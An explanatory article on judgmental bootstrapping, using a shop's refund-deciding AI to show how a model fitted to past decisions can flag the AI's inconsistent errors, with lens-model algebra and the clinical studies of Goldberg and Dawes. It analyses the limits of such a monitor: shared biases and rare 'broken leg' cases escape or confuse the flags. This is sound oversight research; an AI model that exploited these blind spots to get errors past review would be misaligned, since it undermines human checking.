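# Using a simple model of an AI's past decisions to catch its inconsistent errors

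## What it means to fit a model to a decision maker

Judgmental bootstrapping is a method of improving on a person's judgments that uses only the judgments themselves. A researcher collects a person's past decisions, fits a simple statistical model that predicts those decisions from the facts of each case, and then lets the model decide new cases in the person's place. Psychologists worked the method out in the 1960s on clinicians and admissions committees, and the model often turned out to be more accurate than the person behind it. The usual explanation is that people follow a fairly sensible policy unevenly, and the model keeps the policy and loses the unevenness. AI systems can be uneven too, so a model of this kind might correct some of their mistakes or at least point to them. (The statistical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from a dataset, is unrelated.)

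Suppose an online shop uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to decide refund requests. The AI reads the customer's message and the order record, then answers "approve" or "refuse". The shop's database also records five features of each request: the price of the item, the days since delivery, whether the customer opened the package, how many refunds the customer claimed in the past year, and whether the customer attached a photo of damage. After a few months, the shop has several thousand requests on file, each with the AI's answer.

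Here the AI is the *decision maker*, a term that also covers people. The five features are *cues*, which are recorded features of a case that a decision can depend on. The *criterion* is the correct answer, in this case whether the shop owed the customer a refund. The AI's *policy* is the consistent part of how it turns requests into answers.

### Fitting the model

The shop first turns everything into numbers. An approval becomes 1 and a refusal 0, an opened package 1 and an unopened one 0, and so on. It then runs a regression, a standard procedure that finds the weights whose predictions come closest to a set of known values. The known values are the AI's own answers:

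score = a + b₁(price) + b₂(days) + b₃(opened) + b₄(earlier refunds) + b₅(photo)

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the same equation for human experts. It looks like an ordinary forecasting model, except that the expert's forecasts replace the actual outcomes on the left-hand side.

Suppose the regression gives a starting value of 0.90, takes off 0.001 for each dollar of the price, 0.02 for each day, 0.15 for an opened package and 0.10 for each earlier refund, and adds 0.20 for a photo. A customer with no earlier refunds wants money back for a $40 kettle, opened, ten days after delivery, and attaches a photo. The score is 0.71, which is above one half, so the model's answer is to approve. After thirty days, with two earlier refunds and no photo, the same kettle scores −0.09 and the answer is to refuse. (A negative score makes no sense as a probability. Logistic regression,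 the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions, avoids the problem and changes nothing in the logic.)

That formula is a *fitted model*, a simple model trained to reproduce a decision maker's past decisions without using the criterion. A fitted model can be a weighted sum, a short list of if-then rules, a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the case), or, for a system that acts in many steps, an automaton (a map of states and the moves between them).

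Much of the practical advice in Armstrong's handbook chapter applies to the shop. The cues should include anything the decision maker might be using, even if it would never mention it. An interviewer who believes she is judging job skills may be swayed by a candidate's height or accent. But there should be few cues, since regression seldom works well with more than about five. Armstrong suggests more than a hundred cases if they are real, because their cues tend to move together, and at least twenty if the analyst invents them and can vary each cue separately. Inventing cases is easy when the decision maker is an AI, because the shop can write a thousand artificial requests in an afternoon, including odd combinations that no customer has sent, and collect an answer to each.

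*Fidelity* is how often the fitted model agrees with the system it imitates. Maximising fidelity would defeat the purpose, because a model flexible enough to reproduce every past answer would also reproduce the accidental ones, and the shop couldn't use it to catch them. The model therefore has to be too simple to memorise those accidents.

### Why not use the outcomes?

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes "actuarial" models, which analysts fit to the outcome being predicted, from "bootstrapping" models, which they fit to a judge's predictions of that outcome. When good outcome data exist, the actuarial model is the better choice because, as Armstrong explains, knowing what happened is more informative than knowing what somebody expected to happen. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, goes further and argues that when acceptable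 outcome data exist, people should stop making the predictions and look for better cues instead.

Often there are no data on outcomes. In Goldberg's example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist learns what became of callers far too irregularly to support a regression on outcomes. But the interviews are easy to code (age, past attempts, access to a weapon), and the psychologist's ratings are recorded. Armstrong adds forecasts of things that have not happened yet, such as sales of a new product or the effects of a new government programme.

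The refund shop is in a similar position. When the AI approves a request, the shop gets the item back and can inspect it, perhaps two weeks later. When the AI refuses, the customer keeps the item and the shop may never learn who was right. Some cases end in a dispute where both sides have a reasonable argument. The shop's record of outcomes is therefore late, partly contested, and nearly empty for refusals, but it has a complete record of the AI's decisions as soon as the AI makes them.

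### Noise and bias

A model fitted to the AI's decisions, without the criterion, contains no information about refunds that was not already in those decisions. It can be more accurate than the AI only by leaving out some of the AI's errors, so any gain depends on what kind of errors the AI makes.

*Bias* is error that recurs in the same direction in the same kind of case. Armstrong describes a 1984 study in which fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of forty patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with a patient's suspiciousness (0.49), but actual assaults did not (−0.03). A model of those psychiatrists would also give weight to suspiciousness, and would do so in every case. *Noise* is variation in decisions that is not due to anything relevant in the case. Goldberg blames boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction for it in clinicians, who give different answers to the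 same information on different days.

You can measure this second sort of error without outcome data by having someone judge the same cases twice. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues and rate the same profiles again several days later. The two rounds correlated at 0.88 for one of the two judges he reports and 0.84 for the other. Bias is harder to find. The researchers in the psychiatric study could see it only by comparing the predictions with actual assaults.

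Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, because they normally pick each word by a weighted random draw. *Resampling* means asking the same AI the same question several times and comparing or averaging the answers, and it shows this variation directly. The shop can also turn off most of the randomness.

A fully deterministic AI, which always gives the same answer to the same text, can still be inconsistent in the sense the shop cares about. It may approve a request that begins "I'd like to return this kettle" and refuse one with the same facts that begins "This kettle needs to go back". Resampling will never reveal this inconsistency, because each version of the message always gets the same answer. It shows up only when the wording changes and the facts stay fixed. To someone who has only the five columns of the database, though, sensitivity to wording looks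 identical to random variation between samples, because in both cases requests with the same cues get different answers.

A fitted model can smooth out both, but it fully removes the effect of wording only if wording is unrelated to the cues. Suppose the AI is slightly harsher on messages with spelling mistakes, and the database has no column for spelling. If such messages are equally common among all sorts of requests, the regression averages the effect away, and the fitted model treats good and bad spellers alike. The AI's penalty is then noise relative to the five cues, but it is still a bias against customers who spell badly. If bad spellers also tend to forget the photo, some of the penalty ends up in the weight on photos, and the model applies it to everyone who did not attach one.

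### Replacing a decision and flagging it

Once the shop has a fitted model, it can let the model make the decisions, which is judgmental bootstrapping in the strict sense. Or it can let the AI keep deciding and use the model to raise a *flag*, a warning that the AI's decision differs from the model's prediction, so that a person reviews the case before any money is paid.

A fitted model can replace the AI or flag its decisions for review, and these two uses have different standards of success. Suppose the AI decides 1,000 requests, each with two possible answers, and gets 100 wrong. One fitted model disagrees with it on 80 requests, and the AI is wrong on 50 of those. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, so replacing the AI with this model would fix 50 errors and introduce 30, leaving 80. A cruder model disagrees with the AI on 200 requests, and the AI is wrong on 60 of those. Replacing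 the AI with this model would raise the number of errors from 100 to 180. The cruder model is still useful for flagging, because a reviewer who checks those 200 requests finds 60 errors, a rate of 30% compared with 10% overall. The ratio of those two rates, here 3, is the *lift*.

So for yes-or-no decisions, replacing the AI's decisions with the model's reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements, whereas flagging can be worthwhile at a much lower rate if checking takes little effort and mistakes are serious. Flagging misses the AI's errors when the model agrees with them, as it does for 40 errors in the second example. Errors that come from a shared bias will be among them.

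Departures from the model are also sometimes correct. Armstrong discusses what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cues, which are rare but very important facts that the model has no variable for, like a racehorse's broken leg. If a customer writes on day forty that the kettle caught fire, the AI may well approve while the fitted model would refuse, so a good decision would be flagged. The more the AI uses relevant information outside the five columns, the more of its flagged decisions will be correct.

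Nearly all the research on people concerns replacing an expert with a model of his decisions. Goldberg tested whether the model's predictions are more valid than the clinician's, where *validity* is the correlation of the decisions or predictions with the criterion. The comparisons in Armstrong's review likewise score expert and model by overall accuracy. These overall scores don't show whether an expert's worst mistakes cluster in the cases where his decisions differ from the model's predictions, which someone building a monitor for an AI needs to know.

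A model can decide only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, recommended this to medical schools that were unwilling to let a model make all their admissions decisions. Robyn Dawes had fitted a model to the decisions of the graduate admissions committee he sat on and found a score below which the committee had never admitted anyone. Rejecting those applicants at once would have changed no outcome, and Dawes estimated that doing this at all American graduate schools would save $18 million a year.

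### Where the idea came from

The earliest case in Armstrong's history of the method comes from the 1910s, when experts rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. H. D. Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and, in 1917, published a model of the typical judge. Henry A. Wallace, later vice president of the United States, concluded from this work in 1923 that mental work could be studied as systematically as manual labour had been. The model predicted the judges' ratings closely but barely predicted the harvest. It also showed that the judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that length, like most other visible features, was too weakly related to yield to help anyone choose seed. Hughes did not report how accurate the judges were, so we can't tell whether his model predicted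 the harvest better than they did.

Hoffman gave the approach its statistical form in 1960. He called his models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, to warn that they describe a judge only partially. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula explains much about a sample but not everything. Hoffman points out that, for positive cues, X + Y and the square root of X² + 2XY + Y² always give the same number, so correct predictions could never show which one a judge was computing. For the refund shop, this means that even a model with excellent fidelity is no evidence of how the AI reaches its answers.

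Hoffman wanted to describe judgment. A year later, Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, suggested using such a description to make decisions. They proposed that people tell computers how they want decisions made and let the computers make them. Goldberg quotes their suggestion that these "precomputed judgments" may sometimes be better than the ones a person would make case by case. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, applied similar reasoning to factory managers, deriving rules for production and staffing from their own past decisions instead of from a model of costs. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, summarizes Bowman's theory as the claim that managers decide well on average but with high variance. Armstrong reports that the rules would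 have improved on the managers' actual decisions in three of four companies. These groups mostly did not know of one another until Dawes reviewed their work in 1971 and coined the term "bootstrapping".

In an early study of a machine's decisions, Rorer's group programmed a computer with eleven decision policies, such as multiplying two cues together or going by an applicant's lowest score. They added random error until two rounds of decisions on the same cases correlated at only about 0.60, then fitted linear models to the noisy decisions without using their knowledge of the program. The model's output correlated with the error-free policy at 0.99 when that policy was a weighted sum and at 0.88 when it multiplied cues. For nine of the eleven policies, the model fitted to the first round predicted the second-round decisions better than the first-round decisions did. The models fit less well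 when the policy went through the cues one at a time and stopped at the first clear signal.

In 1974, Armstrong did something similar with a complicated computer model that a company used to forecast market share and that nobody there understood. A formula with one cue, 20.7 plus 0.6 times advertising, accounted for 98% of the variation in the model's forecasts.

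## The mathematics of when the model beats its source

Rorer's group could check its fitted models against the error-free policy because it had programmed that policy itself. With a real decision maker, nobody knows the error-free policy. But an analyst who has cases with known right answers can compare the validity of the decisions with that of the fitted model. In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published an equation that splits both validities into the same few parts. Psychologists call it the lens model equation, after Egon Brunswik's picture of the cues as a lens between a judge and the thing judged.

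### The lens model equation

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, set the problem up with an employer who judges job candidates by their qualifications, years of experience and so on, and who later sees how well they perform. Write Y_s for the judgment and Y_e for the performance (s for subject, e for environment). The analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict performance and one to predict the employer's judgment:

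Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

The terms with hats are predictions, and Ŷ_s is the fitted model of the employer. The ε terms are residuals, meaning whatever the predictions miss. Five correlations describe how the pieces relate:

- r_a is the employer's validity, the correlation between Y_s and Y_e.
- R_e is the linear predictability of the criterion, the correlation between Ŷ_e and Y_e.
- R_s is the linear predictability of the decision maker, the correlation between Ŷ_s and Y_s.
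- G is the matching index, the correlation between Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s. It equals 1 if the employer weights the cues in the same proportions as the best linear formula for performance.
- C is the correlation between ε_e and ε_s. It is positive if the employer knows something about performance that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

To derive the equation, rescale Y_e and Y_s so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is then the same as their covariance. Substitute the right-hand sides and multiply out:

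r_a = cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) + cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

Ordinary regression always leaves residuals that have zero correlation with every cue. Since Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s are weighted sums of cues, any covariance between a prediction and a residual is zero, and the two middle terms disappear. A covariance is a correlation times the two standard deviations. R_e² is the share of the criterion's variance that its regression accounts for, so Ŷ_e has a standard deviation of R_e and ε_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the employer's side with R_s. So:

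r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The equation is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't assume that the employer computes a weighted sum or that performance depends on one.

The fitted model's validity, r_m, is the correlation between Ŷ_s and the criterion. The covariance of Ŷ_s with Y_e is G R_e R_s, because ε_e again contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation of Ŷ_s, which is R_s, gives:

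r_m = G R_e

R_s has dropped out. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe this product as the validity that a judge's strategy would have if the judge applied it with perfect consistency. Subtracting the decision maker's validity from the model's gives the gain from replacing one with the other:

r_m − r_a = G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The term with G is what the model gains by being consistent, and the term with C is what it loses by leaving out valid judgment that doesn't fit a weighted sum.

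For yes-or-no decisions, the identity still holds if the refund shop codes approvals as 1 and refusals as 0 and runs ordinary regressions. It fails for logistic regression, whose residuals can correlate with the other model's predictions, so the two middle terms have to be kept. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* applies this longer version to nurses' judgements of whether patients were at risk, with three residual correlations in place of one. r_m is the validity of the model's score, so once the shop cuts the score at one half to get a yes or no, it has to count errors instead.

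### A worked example

Goldberg's 29 clinical psychologists used eleven questionnaire scores to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. Their average values were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08, which make √(1 − R_e²) = 0.89 and √(1 − R_s²) = 0.64.

Model's validity: 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

Gain from consistency: 0.31 × 0.23 = 0.07

Loss of valid judgment: 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05

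Without rounding, the difference is 0.027, or about 0.03. Goldberg reports an average validity of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. So the models lost more than half of what they gained from consistency, because the psychologists knew a little that a weighted sum of the scores could not express.

A model therefore beats its source if the policy behind the decisions is sound (G is well above zero), the decisions often stray from a weighted sum of the cues (R_s is well below 1), and little of that straying is valid (C is small). The criterion's predictability also matters in principle. If the cues predicted the criterion perfectly, the residual part would vanish, and the model would beat any decision maker with positive validity and less than perfect consistency.

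The condition on C is stricter than it looks. Rearranging the formula, the model wins only if

C < [G R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] × √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

For Goldberg's averages, the limit is 0.13. If his psychologists had been more predictable, with an R_s of 0.95 and everything else unchanged, the limit would have been 0.06. A decision maker who rarely departs from a linear rule can therefore outperform a model even if those departures are only slightly valid.

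Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and C largely determined the result in two of his samples. In a group of 181 patients, G was only 0.24 and C was 0.19, and the average psychologist beat the model by 0.07. In another group, C was −0.16, so the psychologists' departures from their own linear policies tended to be wrong, and the model won by 0.10. That group had only 42 patients, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure.

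### Camerer's general conditions

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined this algebra with evidence on the values these quantities take in people, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Camerer argued that an analyst without a criterion can therefore apply it "blindly" and still be confident of an improvement.

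The word "slightly" follows from the formula. If C is zero, replacing a decision maker with the model divides validity by R_s, so an R_s of 0.80 raises validity by one quarter. Any positive C makes the gain smaller. Goldberg's hopeful example, a suicide-prevention psychologist whose validity rises from 0.40 to 0.50, requires an R_s of 0.80 and no valid judgment outside the linear model.

The word "blindly" is harder to defend. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, object that Camerer's review included laboratory tasks, and people beat their models in several of the realistic tasks on their own list. Managers at life insurance agencies beat theirs by 0.08 when predicting which salesmen would succeed, and polygraph interpreters beat theirs by 0.06. Clinicians estimating IQ from Rorschach inkblot profiles did so by 0.14 and 0.17, but those models were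 probably poor because they had ten cues and only thirty profiles.

Camerer's conclusion also depends on what is plausible for human judges. People judging a familiar task usually get the direction of the main cues right, and their valid departures from a linear rule are usually small. Neither has to be true of an AI system, and an analyst can't check either one without the criterion.

### Noise and lawful judgment look the same to a regression

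Karelaia and Hogarth call R_s the consistency with which a judge executes a decision rule. That name fits only if the rule is linear in the recorded cues. Suppose the shop's AI refuses every opened item that costs more than $200 and otherwise ignores the price. Even if it followed this rule perfectly, R_s would be below 1, because no weighted sum of the cues reproduces the rule exactly. So 1 − R_s includes both noise and consistent judgment that the regression can't represent, such as any use of facts outside the five columns.

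Repeated judgments of the same cases separate them. Call the correlation between two rounds of decisions r_ss. If the noise in one round is independent of the noise in the other, the variance of the decisions divides into three shares:

linear policy: R_s²

lawful judgment that the linear model misses: r_ss − R_s²

noise: 1 − r_ss

If R_s is again 0.77, the linear policy accounts for 59% of the variance. If the two rounds correlate at 0.90, only 10% is noise, and the remaining 31% is lawful variance that the linear policy misses. If they correlate at 0.65, the noise is 35% and the lawful remainder just 6%. Goldberg believed that most human clinicians resembled the second case, since regressions predicted their judgments about as well as their reliability allowed.

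The split affects which remedy is better. Averaging a decision maker's answers over many repetitions removes the noise, keeps all the lawful judgment, and raises validity from r_a to r_a/√r_ss. With Goldberg's averages and an r_ss of 0.65, the averaged answers would reach 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the fitted model. With an r_ss of 0.90 they would reach only 0.30, so the fitted model would beat even a noise-free copy of the decision maker, because it would also discard a lot of lawful judgment that was nearly worthless. The two remedies break even at an r_ss of about 0.84. Asking a clinician to judge every patient twenty times is impractical, but resampling an AI costs very little, so averaging is a practical alternative to a fitted model for an AI, which it seldom was for a person.

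A deterministic AI's two rounds would correlate perfectly, so the shop can instead word the same requests in two ways and correlate the decisions across the wordings. The same three shares then apply, with sensitivity to wording counted as noise.

### Many weights, few cases

The formula r_m = G R_e describes a model whose weights match the decision maker's policy exactly. But an analyst has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy decisions, so the estimated weights reflect some of the random errors in that sample. The model then applies the same weights to every later case, which turns noise in the decision maker into bias in the model.

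A standard approximation shows how much this costs. With k cues and n past decisions, errors in the weights add a variance of about

w = (1 − R_s²) × k / (n − k − 1)

to the model's scores on new cases, and its validity shrinks by a factor of √[R_s² / (R_s² + w)]. Goldberg's data allow a check. In a sample of 200 patients, where R_s averaged 0.84, models fitted to all the cases beat the psychologists by 0.05 on average. The approximation predicts that the gain should fall to about 0.02 for models fitted to 50 cases and to almost nothing for models fitted to 33, which is three cases per cue. On patients that the models had not seen, Goldberg found gains of 0.02 and 0.01.

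Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says that regression needs fifteen or twenty cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. For the shop's five cues, that means 75 to 100 requests. He was writing about regressions on outcomes, and decisions are often easier to predict, so somewhat fewer requests may be enough. Several thousand recorded decisions are plenty for five cues, but they would be too few if the shop added a column for every word in the customer's message.

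Dawes also reports that he and Bernard Corrigan built models with random weights, fixing only the signs so that each cue counted in the right direction. For Goldberg's patients, these models had an average validity of 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the models of the psychologists and 0.34 for equal weights. Random weights did nearly as well because weighted sums with the same signs tend to agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if X and Y are positively correlated. G is therefore usually high once the signs are right, and much of a fitted model's success may depend little on the details of anyone's expertise. This suggests testing equal weights against the fitted model when the goal is to replace the AI. To flag the AI's departures from its own usual practice, the shop still needs the AI's weights.

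### Bias survives the modelling

Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges all weight some piece of information badly, a simulation of them will too.

In the lens model equation, wrong weights lower G. The best linear formula for the criterion has a validity of R_e and the fitted model has a validity of G R_e, so wrong weights reduce validity by R_e (1 − G). For Goldberg's psychologists, the reduction is 0.15, about five times the 0.03 they would have gained by replacing their judgments with their models' predictions.

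A more general version doesn't need the lens model. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats each judgment as the sum of true quality, a bias that stays with the evaluator, and noise that is new each time. If the three parts are uncorrelated and have variances T, B and N, the judgments have a validity of √[T / (T + B + N)], and removing all the noise raises it to √[T / (T + B)]. When the three variances are equal, validity rises from 0.58 to 0.71. When the bias has four times the variance of each of the other two, it rises only from 0.41 to 0.45. Collecting more decisions brings the fitted model closer to that ceiling but can't raise it any higher.

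Pooling several decision makers' judgments before fitting the model reduces their biases only to the extent that they don't share them. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's. Their pooled verdicts would look much steadier but be almost as biased as before. He expects language models that learned from the same data to share much of their bias, so fitting one model to the pooled answers of several AIs may not cancel their mistakes.

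Correlations also can't detect a constant bias. If the AI is too generous by the same amount in every case, r_a and G don't change. The fitted model copies the extra generosity into its starting value, so the shop keeps paying refunds it doesn't owe.

The worst case is a negative G, where the policy tends to rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose G is −0.5, R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.7 and C is zero. The decisions then correlate with the criterion at −0.21, and the fitted model correlates at −0.30. The model does worse because it applies the same harmful policy without the noise that had weakened its effect. This can happen with AI systems. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that language models often ranked texts in reverse order when they judged whether a human or an AI had written them.

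The shop can't detect a negative G from the decisions alone, because a policy with a negative G can be perfectly consistent and easy to model with excellent fidelity. The shop needs some information about the criterion, though far less than a regression on outcomes would require. If a person properly investigates fifty refund requests, the resulting correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction. That is too imprecise for tuning weights but good enough to tell a policy with a validity of 0.5 from one with a negative validity. The fifty should include the less common kinds of request, since G can be positive overall and negative for, say, expensive electronics.

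### Broken legs

Meehl's "broken leg" problem, which the kettle fire illustrated, comes from missing facts, not wrong weights. Adding a cue for such a fact would hardly help, because an analyst can't estimate a weight for something that happens once in a thousand cases.

A decision maker who notices such facts has a positive C, and the fitted model loses that advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that judges use facts that researchers fail to record. Across the studies they pooled, C averaged 0.13 where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 where researchers gave them the values. An AI that reads a customer's whole message also has to find or infer the cues, while its fitted model uses only the five columns.

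Because these facts are rare, they barely affect an overall score. Suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 requests mention a fire or an injury. The AI handles all ten correctly, while a fitted model gets them all wrong but corrects forty of the AI's other mistakes. The model makes thirty fewer errors, but it refuses a refund to someone whose kettle burned the kitchen. Penalising errors symmetrically would certainly be wrong here. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that lens model correlations implicitly do this, penalising errors by their squared size, and that this may be the wrong penalty in practice.

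If an exception keeps coming back, the shop can add a column for it and include it in the model. For other exceptions, the shop can let the AI keep deciding and use the model only to flag decisions.

### How many errors a flag can catch

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Its settled policy gives the wrong answer in 100 of them, and 5% of all decisions then flip at random. Of the 900 cases where the policy is right, 45 flip and become errors. Of the 100 where it is wrong, 5 flip and become correct. The AI therefore makes 95 + 45 = 140 errors.

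If the shop has a perfect model of the policy, the model disagrees with the AI exactly where a decision flipped. It raises 50 flags, and 45 of them are errors. The *precision*, the share of flags that are errors, is 90%. The *recall*, the share of errors that get a flag, is 45 out of 140, or 32%. The other 95 errors come from the policy itself, so the model reproduces them and flags none.

If the policy is wrong in a share p of cases, a perfect model's flags have a precision of 1 − p, however often the decisions flip. Recall does depend on the flip rate. If 1% of decisions flipped instead of 5%, the model would catch 9 errors out of 108, or 8%. At 20% it would catch 180 out of 260, or 69%. So it makes sense to find out what share of the AI's errors is noise before building such a monitor, because no improvement to the model can raise recall above that share.

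The flags are misleading for types of request that the policy mostly gets wrong. If the policy answers a type of request wrongly 60% of the time, only 40% of the flagged decisions are errors, compared with 60% of the unflagged ones, so a reviewer who follows the flags would spend time on the better decisions.

Real slips are also unlikely to be spread evenly. An AI probably wavers most on borderline requests, where the model's score is close to one half and a disagreement between the two is weak evidence of a slip. The shop could flag a disagreement only when the score is far from one half, which would cut doubtful flags but miss the slips on close calls. This would not help with broken legs. The burnt kettle gets a very low score, so the AI's correct approval would look like one of its most obvious mistakes.

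Suppose that in 100 of the 900 cases where the policy is right, it relies on something the five columns omit, and the fitted rule gives the opposite answer. The AI still makes 140 errors. In 95 of these exceptions, it decides correctly but is flagged because it disagrees with the rule. In the other 5, its decision flips, so it is wrong but agrees with the rule and isn't flagged. Among the 900 cases that aren't exceptions, 45 decisions flip and are flagged, and 40 of those are errors. The shop now has 140 flags, of which 40 are errors.

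| | Perfect model of the policy | Rule that misses 100 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 140 |
| Errors among the flags | 45 | 40 |
| Precision | 90% | 29% |
| Recall | 32% | 29% |
| Lift | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Errors if it replaces the AI | 100 | 200 |

The perfect model is good as both a replacement and a monitor. The rule that misses exceptions would be a bad replacement but still has some value as a monitor, since 140 decisions picked at random would contain only about 20 errors.

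That advantage shrinks as the number of exceptions grows. With about 216 exceptions in 1,000 decisions, and everything else the same, the rule would raise about 244 flags with a precision of 14%. That equals the AI's overall error rate, so the shop would do just as well checking requests at random.

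## Professionals compared with models of their own judgments

The lens model equation gives the conditions under which a model fitted to a person's judgments outperforms that person. Between 1961 and 1976, researchers tested how often this happens in practice by comparing clinicians, students, an admissions committee, factory managers and loan officers with models of their own judgments. The models usually did slightly better. Robyn Dawes then replaced the experts' weights with random ones and lost very little accuracy, which raised the question of what the experts' judgments had contributed to the models.

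### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

The best-documented comparison is Goldberg's study of 29 clinical psychologists. It used data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis, and 47% were psychotic and the rest neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's eleven scores from a long questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and placed every patient on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl fixed how many patients could go on each step, so the psychologists' beliefs about the frequency of psychosis did not affect the result.

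The task should have suited people, because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scores distinguished the two groups, and a weighted sum can't represent most patterns.

The clinicians' validities ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, averaging 0.28, while their models averaged 0.31. If these had been yes-or-no judgments on an evenly split group, the clinicians would have been correct about 64 times in 100 and the models between 65 and 66 times. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) beat their clinicians. Dawes later gave the count as 26, and other writers have repeated it, but Goldberg's table shows four clinicians ahead of their models.

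Those four were ahead by 0.01 or less. The largest gain for a model was 0.07, and the median was 0.02. The 86% is how often the models won, so it is little guide to how much anyone would gain by using them.

The models usually outperformed the clinicians even when fitted to few cases. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. In the hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 models outperformed them when fitted to the full 200 patients, and 62% did when fitted to only 33.

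The clinicians clearly beat the models of their judgments only in the group of 181 patients, by 0.20 to 0.13. Averaging all 29 ratings of each patient widened the gap to 0.26 against 0.15. It also raised C, which measures valid judgment outside the linear model, from 0.19 to 0.33. Averaging should have cancelled the clinicians' departures from a weighted sum if these were individual hunches, so the clinicians seem to have shared some real knowledge about those patients that a weighted sum of the scores couldn't represent.

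Goldberg marks that sample and two others as "uncontaminated", which usually means that the staff who made the official diagnoses didn't rely on the test under study. In the other four samples, the criterion may partly reflect the same scores that the models use. The models did better than the clinicians in the other two uncontaminated samples, by 0.02 and 0.10, but those samples had only 77 and 42 patients. Across all three uncontaminated samples, the models are ahead by 0.02 in a plain average, but the clinicians are ahead by 0.02 when the average is weighted by the number of patients. The models' overall advantage therefore depends on the samples with the more doubtful criterion.

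### Why modelling the average didn't help

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings and treated the averages as the ratings of a single "composite judge". Its validity was 0.35, higher than that of the typical clinician or the typical model, and only four clinicians did better. When he fitted a model to the composite's ratings, the model's validity was slightly lower, at 0.33.

Averaging clinicians' judgments removes the same errors that modelling does, so it leaves less error for a model to remove. If a tired clinician rates one patient too high, that is only one of 29 ratings, and another clinician's lapse is as likely to be too low. If the lapses are independent, the average keeps only 1/29 of their variance, or about 3%. The composite was accordingly much more predictable than the typical clinician, with an R_s of 0.89 compared with 0.77.

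That left little noise for a model to remove, but the model still threw away whatever the clinicians jointly knew that didn't fit a weighted sum. The formula for the gain gives both sides:

Gain from consistency: 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 = 0.04

Loss of valid judgment: 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.05

Without rounding, the difference is the drop of about 0.02 that Goldberg found.

Averaging also cancelled out some of the clinicians' individual weighting habits, which raised G from 0.68 to 0.72. Averaging twenty-nine answers from one AI to the same question would only reduce the noise, because all the answers come from one policy.

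The composite requires every clinician to judge every patient. Where their time is scarce, Goldberg suggests fitting a model to the composite once and using that instead, which lowers validity by 0.02 but means none of the 29 clinicians has to judge new patients. The best model of a single clinician would have been even better. Its validity was 0.43, close to the 0.46 of the best possible linear formula, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that clinician without the diagnoses. The predictability of a clinician's ratings was unrelated to their accuracy. Clinicians whose ratings resembled the composite had models about as accurate as the composite's, while those whose ratings differed from it had models that were either much better or much worse.

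Goldberg's earlier formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44 and beat all 29 clinicians. Dawes knew of one attempt to use it in practice, at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, but the hospital dropped the formula because it made obvious errors. A formula that makes fewer mistakes than a clinician can still lose people's trust if a clinician would notice its mistakes at a glance.

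### Students and an admissions committee

The largest gain came from judges with much less training. In a 1971 experiment by Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other psychology students from ten facts about each, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. The students' predictions had an average validity of 0.33, and the models of those predictions averaged 0.50. Dawes reports that each of the 80 models was more accurate than the student it was based on. In a repeat with 41 students at the University of Oregon, the students averaged 0.37 and the models 0.43, and 40 of the models were more accurate than their students.

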